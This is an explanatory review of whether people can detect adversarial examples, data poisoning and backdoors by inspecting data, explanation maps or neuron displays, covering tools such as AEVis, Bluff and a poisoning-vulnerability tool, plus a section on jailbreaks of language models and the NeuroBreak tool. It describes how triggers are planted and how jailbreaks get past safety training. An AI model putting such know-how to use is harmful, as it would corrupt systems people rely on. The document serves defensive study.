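# Human inspection as a defence against adversarial attacks: what people can detect in data and neurons, and what they miss

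## What is inspected, by whom, and how detection is measured

Machine-learning models learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter learns from past emails, and the sign reader in a car learns from photographs of roads. An attacker can make a model go wrong by altering the examples it learns from, the inputs it receives once it is running, or the model itself. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them.

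Most defences against adversarial attacks are programs. Human-in-the-loop inspection replaces or supplements them with a person. An engineer, a security analyst, a radiologist or a paid volunteer looks at data, at explanations of a model's output or at displays of its neurons (the small units that make up a network), and decides whether someone has tampered with anything. How well people do this depends on what they inspect and on how detection is defined.

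### An input, a training record, a model

The usual example of a tampered input is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it, which researchers have used to fool a road-sign classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this attack and defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. It also describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sent pages it could not classify to security analysts for review. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these pages. The attackers had used only simple techniques (cropping, masking and blurring).

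For research the idea has a compact form. Take an input x, say an image, with the true label y, and a model f. The attacker adds a change δ and succeeds if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε, the perturbation size, is the largest change allowed. For images, the usual measure is the largest change to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 4 lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 4 levels, less than 2% of the range. The formula also counts the model's ordinary mistakes, since δ may be zero, so researchers normally start from images that the model gets right.

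In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all used some version of the rule that an attacker may change an input by at most ε, which the reviewers thought a poor stand-in for perception. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change by the usual measures, but hardly anyone notices it. Two images at the same numerical distance from an original can look very different from each other. What a viewer notices also depends on how much time she has and whether she has any reason to look.

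Gilmer and colleagues proposed grading attacks by the requirement the altered input must meet. Under the strictest grade, a person who compares the input with the original must find no difference. Looser grades require only that the content survive (a picture of a person must still show that person), or that the input look real enough to raise no suspicion. The difference between the strictest grade and the suspicion grade matters for inspection because an inspector at work rarely has the original, so a change that anyone could spot side by side may go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change. For example, pirates who stream a boxing match crop the picture openly, and their viewers don't mind.

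The second place to look is the training data. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training records to change what the finished model does. Some attacks crudely damage the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which spam stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate mail caused spam filters to block good messages. Damage on that scale usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, but a backdoor may not. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the attacker plants together with a trigger, the input pattern that sets it off. In the earliest version, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The finished classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

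If a photograph of a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", an attentive person can notice the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, every altered record has a label that looks correct, so the inspector has only the pixels to go on. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which used road-sign images at ε = 4, concludes from samples that people training a model could not identify poisoned images by looking, and that nobody could check every image by hand. The researchers trained a small network to sort the images instead. Evidence that people can see the poisoning would not answer the objection that there are too many images to check.

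People can also inspect the model itself. Developers often download a network that someone else trained and adapt it. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of tools for visualising networks, lists this among the common practices of people who use models without being specialists. Whoever trained the network may have poisoned its training data or edited the network directly, and the developer may never see the training records. Running the model on ordinary test inputs is little help, since a competent attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain. But the developer has the network and can examine its individual neurons.

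### What a person sees when looking at a neuron

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function φ. Its output, called its activation, is a = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the weights w and the constant b come from training. Image networks apply the same weights across the whole picture, which gives a grid of activations that are high wherever some pattern occurs, such as an edge, a stripe or a patch of fur. Work on image models usually treats this whole grid, called a channel, as one neuron.

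An analyst can compare how a network responds to a clean photograph and to the attacked version of it. Neurons that respond more strongly to the attacked version are called excited neurons, and those that respond less are called suppressed neurons. Tracing the strongly responding or strongly changed neurons from layer to layer, along the connections between them, gives an activation pathway. Visual analytics tools, which combine computation with interactive charts so that a person can explore data or a model, display these comparisons and pathways.

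An activation value such as 7.3 means little to a person by itself, so inspection tools add pictures. A feature visualisation is a generated image meant to show what a neuron responds to. A program adjusts an image step by step to maximise the neuron's activation, and the result is often a dreamlike texture of eyes or feathers. An explanation map, often called a saliency map, is a heat map laid over a single image, bright on the regions that influenced the model's prediction for that image. If a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign and the map is bright on a sticker, the inspector can investigate the sticker as a possible cause.

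Both pictures are generated by additional algorithms, which have faults of their own. Hohman and colleagues noted work in which some heat-map methods gave incorrect results. They also reported an unresolved doubt about whether a neuron has one consistent meaning across different inputs and, if it does, whether the image generated by feature visualisation captures it.

### Where the hope came from

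Adversarial examples became famous partly because they don't fool people, or not in the same way they fool networks. A network might classify an altered image of a cat as a dog, while a person still sees a cat. It is natural to conclude that a person could catch the network's mistakes.

That conclusion confuses recognising that a picture shows a cat with noticing that someone has changed the picture. With a small ε, a viewer may recognise the cat perfectly and not notice the change at all. She could still compare her answer with the model's and flag every disagreement, but then she has to classify every item herself, and a disagreement alone does not distinguish an attack from an ordinary error. People can also be fooled. Gilmer and colleagues point to camouflage and disguises, and to evidence that small perturbations can mislead people who have very little time to look.

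The best-known proposal in visualisation research to use human inspection as a defence comes from a survey by Hohman and colleagues. They list protection against adversarial attacks among the open problems, and write that visualisation could have great impact there by showing how attacks work, detecting them and helping to protect systems. Their example is an interactive tool in which a user picks a handwritten digit, increases the strength of an attack and watches the classifier's scores change in a bar chart. It is a teaching aid, and the user knows about the attack because she starts it herself. They concede in the same passage that people cannot see some of the changes that attacks make. Elsewhere they note that papers on visual analytics systems commonly show example use cases, that some also test users, and that most work from the AI side includes no user study. The proposal was reasonable,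 but nobody had shown that it worked.

In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, a short paper with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) argue for research on human inspection. They write that users are generally "unable to detect adversarial images" and so rely on explanation maps, which an attacker can also distort. They show one adversarial image whose map reveals the class the attacker was aiming for, and another whose manipulated map hides it. They suggest predicting where a human would look in a picture and comparing that with the regions the model relied on, since a mismatch might reveal a manipulated image, but they note that models of human attention are also open to attack.

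McCoppin and colleagues report no experiment to support their sentence about users, so it is best read as the working assumption of people close to the problem. Their questions are more useful, and they propose exploring them with a prototype in which users sort image cards into "poisoned" and "benign". How does an analyst compare with an automatic detector? Which explanations do users find useful and convincing? Do explanations that resist manipulation make people better at the task? Which attacks are really invisible, and which tools could make them easier to see? Asking about "useful" and "convincing" together is risky, because a manipulated map may be very convincing.

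### Scoring an inspector

When an inspector flags the images she thinks someone has altered, two numbers describe her performance. The hit rate is the share of altered images that she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that she flags. Neither rate means much alone, because an inspector who flags every image has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

An inspector's hit rate and false-alarm rate also depend on how cautious she is. If she is told to be more careful, both will probably rise, even though she is no better at telling tampered items from clean ones. The usual remedy is to plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every level of caution. The area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve summarises performance, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Because tampered items are usually rare, even a low false-alarm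 rate can produce more false alarms than true detections.

Many experiments use a forced choice so that the score doesn't depend on how cautious the annotators are. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), annotators saw groups of five images, one poisoned and four clean, and had to pick the poisoned one, over 200 groups for each dataset. Guessing would be right 20% of the time on average. The paper reports a "success fooling rate", the share of groups in which the annotator picks wrongly, so a rate of 80% is what guessing would give. With 200 groups, someone guessing would get between about 14% and 26% right in 95% of runs, so a test of this size cannot rule out a small real ability to spot poisoned images.

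This forced-choice test is easier than inspecting a real dataset. The annotators knew that exactly one picture in each set of five was bad, could compare it with four clean ones, and had been warned about possible backdoor patterns. An engineer checking a hundred thousand photographs has none of these advantages. People who fail the test would therefore be unlikely to find the bad pictures in such a dataset, but passing it doesn't show that they could.

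A rating task is closer to ordinary work. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice adversarial images whose changes are not limited by a bound ε, asks each participant to rate how modified each of 106 images looks. The set mixes real and altered images, assigned at random, so a participant may never see both versions of the same picture. The ratings of real images matter as much as the others because they show how often people see tampering where there is none. The framework includes six attention checks, some of which are plainly altered pictures and others instructions to choose a particular answer. All six come in the first three-quarters of the session so that participants don't fail them because they are tired.

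### Explaining an attack and detecting one

Detecting an attack is harder than explaining one. A person explaining an attack starts with the clean input and the attacked one, or with a trigger that someone has already found, and tries to work out how the model went wrong, whereas a person trying to detect one has a single image, dataset or model and does not know whether anything is wrong with it. The definition of an excited neuron above fits the easier task, because computing it requires knowing which input was attacked and which is its clean counterpart.

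Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the difference experimentally in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They were motivated by the case of an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing knee arthritis from X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Nobody attacked this model, but the tag works much as a trigger does, so they built their faulty models by adding a tag, stripes or a background blur to training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the same signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class.

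They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants were warned that the model might rely on such signals, and some saw one of three kinds of explanation while others saw only the predictions. Without the warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model conclusively. Its median rating was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none. With the warning, only the method that tests a model against a concept the user names beforehand brought the median down to 2. The warning also lowered ratings of a sound model. Among people who saw no explanation, its median rating was 4 without the warning and 3 with it. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but a false-alarm rate is meant to measure this kind of added suspicion.

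*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods when the fault is unknown, and argues that some may be effective after all. But the score measures the explanation method, and a calculation may pick up differences between the explanations of faulty and sound models that a person would not notice or know how to interpret.

Several kinds of evidence help show whether inspection works. Case studies with visual analytics tools can show what experts make of an attack they already know about. Perception experiments and reader studies with specialists can measure hit rates and false alarms, but they use a prepared set of items and usually hint to participants that something is wrong. Tests of explanation maps can show whether the maps improve detection. Blind searches, in which someone plants a fault and others look for it without knowing what it is, are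 closest to real detection but take a lot of resources. Calculations and proofs can set limits on what any inspector could achieve, as long as their assumptions hold.

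## Case studies: tools that show the neurons an attack excites or suppresses

In 2017 a machine-learning team won two competitions in fooling image classifiers, but its members found that explaining why their attacks succeeded was slow. To study an attacked image, they used their experience to choose a layer of the network, looked at the neurons with the highest activations, and tried another layer if they found nothing. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) worked with two members of the team on AEVis, a visual analytics tool to show them where to look. Other groups have since built similar tools, and case studies of these tools are the main evidence on what an analyst can learn from watching neurons during an attack.

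### AEVis: critical neurons and their connections

A high activation is a poor guide to what matters. Liu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog in which the most active neuron responds to a ball. They therefore define the critical neurons as the smallest set that gives nearly the same prediction on its own. For an image x, the tool looks for the set S that minimises

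(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|²

Here p(x) is the network's prediction, p(x; S) is its prediction when only the neurons in S contribute, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small sets. An exact search would take far too long in a network with millions of neurons, so AEVis handles each layer separately, treats each channel as one unit, and estimates a channel's contribution from its activation and from how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in that activation. In the sheepdog photograph, this method selects channels for the dog's ears and head but not for the ball.

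The analyst begins with a map of the network's layers, where dots show how similar the activations are for the clean and the attacked images, with 1 meaning the same pattern. She opens a layer where the similarity drops and sees its critical channels grouped into boxes by whether they matter only for the clean images, only for the attacked images, or for both. Clicking on a channel brings up a heat map of its activations and image patches that show what it responds to.

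In the main case study, one of the two experts examined a 101-layer network that correctly classified 96.3% of 1,000 clean images but only 0.9% of their attacked versions. He chose an attacked photograph of a panda that the network had labelled as a guenon, a kind of monkey, then added ten more panda photographs and their attacked versions, for eleven clean and eleven attacked images. The similarity between the two groups stayed near 1 through the early layers, fell sharply at one layer and then dropped to 0. At the layer with the sharp fall, the channel with the largest difference responded to black patches like a panda's ears, but only in the clean images. Deeper in the network, a channel for panda faces was also suppressed in the attacked images.

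This explained why the network no longer labelled the image "panda", but not why the new label was "guenon". The expert compared the attacked image with ordinary photographs of monkeys and found that a channel for monkey faces responded strongly to the top right corner of the attacked image, where there was no monkey. After looking closely, he noticed a dark strip with a bright strip on each side, which resembles the markings on a guenon's face.

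The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues report no test of it, such as painting over the strip to see whether the label changes. An expert looking for something like a monkey's face in a picture is likely to find it. The second case study, on an older network that labelled the panda as a beagle, has the same weakness. The tool showed no clear layer at which the panda and beagle images came together, so the other expert chose one from his own knowledge and concluded that the network had taken the panda's black ear for a beagle's nose.

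### Massif: neurons in three groups

*Massif* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020), a prototype from the Georgia Institute of Technology, has a simpler display. It draws one graph of the neurons and connections that respond most strongly to clean images of a class and another for the attacked images, then merges the two. Suppressed neurons appear on the left, excited neurons (called "emphasized") on the right, and neurons important to both sets of images in the middle. A picture represents each neuron, and hovering over it shows patches of real photographs that strongly activate that neuron.

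The tool also varies the strength of the attack and records which neurons change first. Within each group, it places the neurons that a weak attack can change closest to the middle. The idea is that an engineer protecting the network should start with these, because they are the easiest to manipulate.

In the example, an attack makes the InceptionV1 network label pandas as armadillos. In one late layer, the analyst finds three excited neurons that look related to an armadillo's skin. They respond to scales, baskets and bumpy texture, and the scales neuron is the easiest to excite. She then traces the bumpy-texture neuron's connections back to the previous layer. They lead to a neuron for black circles, which also responds to unaltered panda images, and to three excited neurons for spider legs, granular texture and the face of a white hairy dog. Only the granular texture is obviously related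 to armadillos.

### Bluff: how to calculate excitation

Later in 2020 the same group published Bluff, which compares attacks of different strengths on the same network. The attack is projected gradient descent, which alters an image in many small steps, each making the wrong answer more likely, while keeping the total change within ε. Here the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and ε runs from 0 to 0.5. These values are not comparable with an ε counted in pixel levels.

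Das, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Bluff*, calculate a neuron's importance in two steps. A channel d produces a grid of activations for each image i, and the first step keeps only the largest value in the grid:

a_d(i) = the maximum of channel d's activations over all positions in image i

The second step takes the median of these maxima over a set of images X:

ã_d(X) = the median of a_d(i) over all images i in X

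The excitation of the neuron is then the difference between two medians:

excitation of d = ã_d(attacked images) − ã_d(clean images)

A positive result means that the attack excites the neuron, and a negative result means that the attack suppresses it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose channel A produces a grid of four activations for the first clean image: 0.2, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Its maximum is 1.1. The table shows the maxima of channel A and a second channel, B, for five clean images and, in the same order, their attacked versions.

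| Channel (invented data) | Maxima, clean | Median, clean | Maxima, attacked | Median, attacked | Excitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1, 0.8, 1.4, 0.9, 6.0 | 1.1 | 3.9, 4.2, 0.7, 4.6, 5.1 | 4.2 | +3.1 |
| B | 5.2, 4.8, 5.5, 3.9, 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.2, 0.9, 1.6, 1.5, 4.4 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

The attack excites channel A and suppresses channel B. Das and colleagues use medians because extreme values affect them less. If the second step used an average, one image that scored 6.0 would raise channel A's clean value to 2.04, nearly twice the median.

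The median also hides how much the clean and attacked images overlap. The clean image that scored 6.0 excites channel A more than any attacked image does, and the third attacked image hardly excites it at all. An inspector who flagged every image on which channel A exceeded 3 would catch four of the five attacked images and wrongly flag one of the five clean ones. At those rates, if one image in a thousand were attacked, she would raise about 250 false alarms for every attack she caught. The formula can therefore give a large excitation even when clean and attacked images overlap a great deal.

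Bluff treats connections in a similar way. For each image, it takes the largest signal passed from one neuron to a neuron in the next layer, then takes the median over the set. It shows only a handful of the highest-scoring neurons in each layer to keep the display readable. Their position and colour show whether they are important for the original class, the attacker's target class, both, or only the attacked images.

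### What Bluff found

In one example, an attack makes the network label photographs of diamondback snakes, which are deadly, as vine snakes, whose venom causes only mild swelling. The attack excited several neurons that respond to the colour blue, for instance in blue birds, although vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues suggest that the attack used these neurons as an indirect route to the neurons for green leaves and green bumps, which the network normally uses to recognise vine snakes, and that a defence might block this route.

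The sheepdog's ball is a reason to be cautious about Bluff, which selects neurons by how strongly they respond. A strong response does not establish that a neuron influences the prediction. Comparing medians helps a little, since a ball that appears in the clean photographs would raise both medians and cancel out. But an attack could still excite the blue neurons as a side effect. Testing this requires switching them off and running the attack again, a feature Das and colleagues left for a later version.

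Das and colleagues also counted attack-only neurons, which are important for the attacked images but for neither of the two classes involved. For the snakes, they found 28 at ε = 0.1 and only 9 at ε = 0.5. The counts were 42 and 16 when the attack turned ambulances into street signs, and 29 and 8 when it turned pandas into armadillos. The neurons at the weaker setting responded to unrelated things, such as spider legs, blue birds and car hoods. The researchers conclude that weak attacks work by exciting many unrelated features a little, which they call "death by a thousand cuts".

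The attacks that are hardest to see in the pixels would leave the most out-of-place neurons, but this may not help an inspector much. The neurons are out of place only in relation to the two snake classes, and the network has 1,000 classes. A neuron for blue birds responds properly to photographs of blue birds, and perhaps to a snake lying on a blue sheet. Bluff can count attack-only neurons because it has the original class of every image.

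The drop in the counts may also come partly from the method. The comparison covers the 30% most activated neurons in each layer, so if a strong attack pushes neurons for the target class into that group, it leaves less room for others. Bluff also includes only the images on which the attack succeeded. A weak attack probably succeeds on fewer images, so the two counts would describe different sets of images. All three pairs of classes show the same trend, but three pairs are too few to be conclusive.

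### The last layer: which neurons are most vulnerable

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines only the last layer of channels instead of tracing pathways. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the activations in this layer, so a neuron's direct contribution to the score is its activation multiplied by its weight. At least in this layer, this measure avoids mistaking a very active neuron with a tiny weight for an important one.

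Their first network sorts small photographs into ten classes and has 512 channels in its last layer. It classified 8,200 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack with ε = 8 pixel levels changed its answer on all 8,200. The tool lists each clean image beside its attacked version. When the analyst selects a pair, the tool plots the contribution of each of the 512 neurons for both images, with bands showing the usual range for each of the two classes. It can then rank the neurons by the gap between the bands.

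In the clearest case, the attack makes the network label planes as cars. Neuron 476, at one end of the ranking, responds to the wheels of planes in clean photographs and to almost nothing in the attacked versions. Neuron 214, at the other end, normally responds to the wheels of cars, but in the attacked photographs it responds to the wheels of the plane. When the attack turns cars into planes, the two neurons swap roles. Li and colleagues infer that the network still detects the wheels after the attack, but with the neuron for the wrong vehicle. This is better evidence than a single panda image because the pattern holds in both directions.

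Neuron 403 contributes about the same amount to the score before and after an attack that makes the model classify a cat as a dog, but it responds to the cat's face in the clean photograph and to its feet in the attacked one. A list of excited and suppressed neurons would probably miss this change, because excitation measures how strongly a neuron responds but not where in the image.

Li and colleagues found neuron 403 with a second measure. They replaced one small patch of the clean image at a time with the same patch from the attacked image and recorded how much the network's probabilities changed. They then looked for neurons whose active region overlapped the patches that changed the probabilities most. On a set of 266 larger photographs, these calculations took about 40 seconds per image on a graphics card. The method also needs the clean original of every image.

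### How the makers evaluated the tools

Both experts in the AEVis case studies had helped design the tool. One praised it for helping him find the causes of errors "quickly and effectively", but he had asked for many of its features, and nobody timed him or compared his explanations with anyone else's. Hailey, the analyst in Massif's usage scenario, is fictional. Das and colleagues planned a laboratory study in which students would delete neurons to make a network more robust, scored by the drop in the attack's success rate. Bluff's makers also wrote usage scenarios as their evidence. They mention positive comments from researchers, students and collaborators, but had only planned user studies when they published it.

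Li and colleagues brought in two outside researchers with doctorates in adversarial deep learning. In sessions of about 90 minutes each, Li's team guided the experts through cases it had already worked out, stopping for comments. One expert wanted to retrain the network with the wheels masked, so that it would have to learn other features of cars. The other suggested pasting a car's wheel into a photograph of a plane, and suspected that a different attack might rank the neurons differently. The tools are probably most useful for producing good research ideas like these. But the experts didn't have to find an explanation themselves, so the sessions don't show how often an analyst working alone would find the right one.

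ADVEx, a teaching tool that You, Tse and Zhao (2023) describe in *Panda or not Panda?*, is the only one of these image tools that was tested with users, but it doesn't display neurons. It shows a network's accuracy, its confidence in each class, and a scatterplot in which images move as the user increases the strength of the attack. Its makers left neurons out so that the tool would work with different networks and attacks.

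You's team recruited 12 people who knew some machine learning but little about attacks on it. The participants took a quiz, explored ADVEx for up to 30 minutes, and took a longer quiz that repeated the earlier questions. The team dropped two people who had done badly on control questions about basic machine learning. The average score of the other ten rose from 65.56% to 91.05%. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from the tool's written tutorial or from meeting the same questions twice. The quiz measured what people had learned about attacks, and participants never had to pick out an attacked image.

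The team also interviewed seven experts, six of whom had taught the subject, after each had tried ADVEx with two attacks and four networks. The experts liked the tool, but it was sometimes hard to distinguish images the network had misclassified before the attack from those it misclassified because of the attack, even though ADVEx users start the attack themselves. The team also criticises an earlier teaching tool that uses handwritten digits, on which the alterations are easy to see. They worry that it could give learners "a false sense of security" about their ability to spot attacked images.

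### Neuron displays for language models

Attacks on language models are often jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapt neuron displays to jailbreaks in *NeuroBreak*. They developed their tool over four months with three specialists in security, trustworthy machine learning and the inner workings of models.

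In NeuroBreak, Zhang and colleagues train a probe for each layer, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers at that layer to separate harmful content from harmless content. The analyst can then follow how harmful content builds up from layer to layer and see where successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks start to differ. Next, the tool picks out neurons that matter for refusing or complying but matter less for the model's other abilities. It sorts them into four types by whether they lean towards harmful content in general and what they contribute in the case at hand. The analyst can also disable neurons to see the effect, an experiment that the Massif and Bluff papers left for later.

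The evaluation covers five kinds of jailbreak, with 100 prompts of each kind for the analysis and a separate 100 for testing. Like the makers of the image tools, Zhang and colleagues use case studies and expert comments, but they also use the results of the analysis to fine-tune the model (train it further). They measure the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that draw a harmful answer according to a separate classifier. They also measure performance on general tasks such as commonsense reasoning and science questions, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. The fine-tuning experiment is a stricter test than expert opinion because an attempt to repair a model can visibly fail.

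The NeuroBreak study is still a test of understanding and repair, because its prompts came from a collection of known jailbreaks and nobody had to find them among ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues note that people can observe these failures in the prompts and answers, and they built NeuroBreak to explain why the failures happen. They also discuss other tools for language models. JailbreakLens and JailbreakHunter analyse jailbreak prompts, AdversaFlow displays the course of red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers), and DeepDecipher shows the activations of single neurons.

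### What detection would need instead

In every image case study, the analyst received clean and attacked images that someone had already sorted, for one network at a time and usually for one attack. AEVis came closest to detection. A separate program scored how likely each image was to be adversarial, and the expert started with the images whose scores were in the uncertain middle range. But the expert already knew which images were attacked. Liu and colleagues leave detecting attacks in a running system to future work.

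An inspector who sees a panda in an image that a network has labelled "guenon" knows the label is wrong, but not whether someone attacked the image or the network made a mistake on its own. A display of neurons might help her tell, but none of the case studies tested this. Li and colleagues left out the 1,800 test images that their network got wrong without any attack. When a network makes an ordinary error, such as mistaking a plane for a car, its neuron for car wheels may well respond too, and the display would then look much the same as it does after an attack.

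Without a clean original, the inspector would have to compare the image with what is normal for the class the network chose. The bands in the tool by Li and colleagues are a start, since they show the usual range of every neuron for a class. But a successful attack moves the neurons of the last layer towards the usual range of the wrong class, so the activations of an attacked plane may look like those of a normal car. Earlier layers might be more revealing, since the attacked pandas in the AEVis case study still resembled clean pandas there, but that comparison also used clean versions of the attacked images.

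A proper test would mix clean images, ordinary mistakes and attacked images in realistic proportions, without telling participants which were which. Some participants would see only the picture and the label, while others would also see the neurons. Comparing the two groups' hit rates and false-alarm rates would show whether seeing the neurons helps, and running an automatic detector on the same images would show whether human inspection adds anything. The test should also include attacks that the tool's makers did not use when designing it, and some by an attacker who knows what the inspector will see. The pictures used to represent neurons could also mislead the inspector, since feature visualisations are not always reliable.

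Finding a backdoor in a downloaded model would be even harder, because the excitation formula requires attacked inputs, and there are none until someone has found the trigger.

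## Case studies: tools that show poisoned training records

An engineer who has the training data can look for tampering there instead of in the neurons. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics*, built a tool that displays a poisoned dataset in several views. It works with two-class classifiers, such as those that separate spam from legitimate email. The user loads a model and its training records, and the tool simulates attacks on them to show which records an attacker could exploit.

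The simulated attacker picks one record, the target, and tries to change the model's answer for it. He can only add new records to the training data, and each carries the label he wants the target to receive. Spam filters are open to this kind of attack because they keep learning from incoming mail. Ma and colleagues also assume the attacker knows everything about the model. This is often unrealistic, but they wanted to see how bad the worst case could be.

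### Scoring each record

The first view is a table with one row for each training record. Two of its measures describe how easily an attacker could change the model's answer for that record.

A record's distance to the decision boundary is how far it would have to move before the model changed its answer. The exact distance is hard to calculate for many models, so the tool estimates it. It starts at the record, moves away in many random directions in steps of equal length, and counts the steps in each direction until the answer changes. The estimate is the step length times the smallest count. If the step is 0.1 and three directions take 7, 3 and 12 steps, the estimate is 0.3. Random directions often miss the shortest route, so the estimate tends to be too high, especially for images with hundreds of pixels.

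The tool estimates the smallest number of records an attacker must insert to change the model's answer for a target record, assuming no limit on insertions. It carries out the attack, inserting records and retraining the model until the answer changes. It does this with two published attack algorithms, so each target record has two estimates. A better algorithm might need fewer insertions.

The tool colours each cost according to the poisoning rate, the number of inserted records as a percentage of the training set:

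| Poisoning rate needed | Colour | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Red | High |
| 5% to 20% | Yellow | Intermediate |
| Over 20% | Green | Low |

In a set of 400 records, a record is red if fewer than 20 insertions are enough. Ma and colleagues consider rates of 20% probably impractical because the attacker would have a high risk of being caught. They don't test this, so the green band depends on an assumption about how well defenders inspect their data. The colours also show how vulnerable records are, not whether anyone has tampered with them, so an untouched dataset can have many red rows.

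### What the tool shows after an attack

When the user clicks a row and chooses an algorithm, the tool compares the model trained on the clean data with the one trained on the poisoned data. A summary chart shows each model's accuracy and the number of each kind of mistake it made.

The next view is a scatterplot of the training records that places similar records close together. Red and blue mark the two classes, a darker border marks each inserted record, and stripes mark records whose predicted class changed. A list beside the plot shows how far each record lies from the decision boundary, with an arrow from its position before the attack to its position after.

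A third view shows the distribution of each feature, such as how often a word appears in an email, with separate bars for the two classes and the inserted records. Users can sort the features by importance to either model.

The last view is a nearest-neighbour graph. It shows the target, the inserted records, and any "innocent" records whose predicted classes changed as a side effect, each linked to the records most similar to it (seven in the case studies). Rings around the target show which classes its neighbours belonged to before the attack and how many of its neighbours are now poisoned.

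The links can also show the impact of one record on another. To calculate the impact of a record n on a record x, the tool retrains the model without n and compares the probabilities the two models give for x:

I(n, x) = |p′(x) − p(x)|

Here p(x) is the probability with n in the training set and p′(x) is the probability without it. If the model gives an email a 70% chance of being spam with n and 55% without it, the impact of n is 0.15.

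### A misread digit and a weakened spam filter

The first case study uses 200 handwritten sixes and 200 eights, classified by logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted pixel values. The analyst chose image 152, an eight, because one of the algorithms needed more insertions for it than for any other image. It needed only 14 inserted images, a poisoning rate of 3.5%, so the whole dataset was in the red band for that algorithm.

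After the attack, the model classified image 152 as a six. Its overall performance hardly changed, and it gave the same answer as before for every other original image, so an accuracy check alone would not have revealed the attack. In the scatterplot, however, the real sixes and eights formed two separate clusters, and the inserted images, all labelled as sixes, extended into the eights as far as image 152. In the neighbour graph, the inserted images connected image 152 to two real sixes.

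The expert thought the attack took little effort because that region had few real images to counteract the inserted ones. He suggested adding more images with verified labels or reducing the number of features. He also noticed that image 152 was still close to the decision boundary, so a later change to the data might undo the attack.

The second case study uses 400 emails, 157 of them spam, each described by 57 numbers such as word frequencies. The analyst looked for the attack that would most reduce recall, the share of spam that the filter catches. An attack on email 40 inserted 51 emails, a poisoning rate of 12.75%. The filter caught 141 of the 157 spam emails before the attack and 127 after it, so recall fell from about 0.90 to 0.81. The filter also reclassified more than 20 other emails from spam to non-spam, most of which had been close to the decision boundary.

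An attack on email 80 needed fewer insertions. It lowered recall by 0.07 with only 29, a rate of 7.25%. The expert warned that an attacker could gradually weaken the filter with several small attacks like this, and that the people running it might need to monitor how new emails get into the training set. The expert reached this good advice by comparing the number of insertions each attack in the table needed.

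Ma and colleagues interviewed four specialists in adversarial machine learning together, one of them a collaborator on the project. The session lasted about an hour and a half, starting with an introduction and a tutorial on the two case studies, after which the experts freely explored the same two datasets. One expert said that the table gave a clear sense of the risk to individual records and would help people start thinking about stronger models, and found the arrows easier to read than tables of numbers. Another thought the impact values might show how to attack with fewer insertions, which is useful to attackers as well as testers. The collaborator said the presenters often had to re-explain the symbols during the first hour.

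### Inspecting the data without the marks

The tool carried out the attacks itself, so it was able to mark the poisoned records before the analyst saw them. An engineer checking a dataset from someone else has no such marks and usually no clean version to compare it with, so she would not see the dark borders, stripes and arrows. If her spam filter is retrained regularly, she could compare it with last month's version, but a fall in recall might also mean that spammers had changed their style.

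Marking the poisoned records matters less if they already stand out. In the digit case, an observant person might have noticed some sixes among the eights, though she would still have had to tell planted images from bad handwriting. In the spam case, the two classes and the inserted emails overlapped heavily, so without the borders she would probably have seen one mixed cloud of points. Controlled experiments are needed to find out whether people recognise unmarked poisoned records.

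The neighbour graph and the impact measure could still help an engineer who suspects a particular answer. If someone complains that the model read an eight as a six, she could find the records with the most impact on that answer and examine them. But an attacker could insert ten nearly identical records. Removing any one of them would change little because the other nine would remain, so each would have a low impact even if together they caused the answer.

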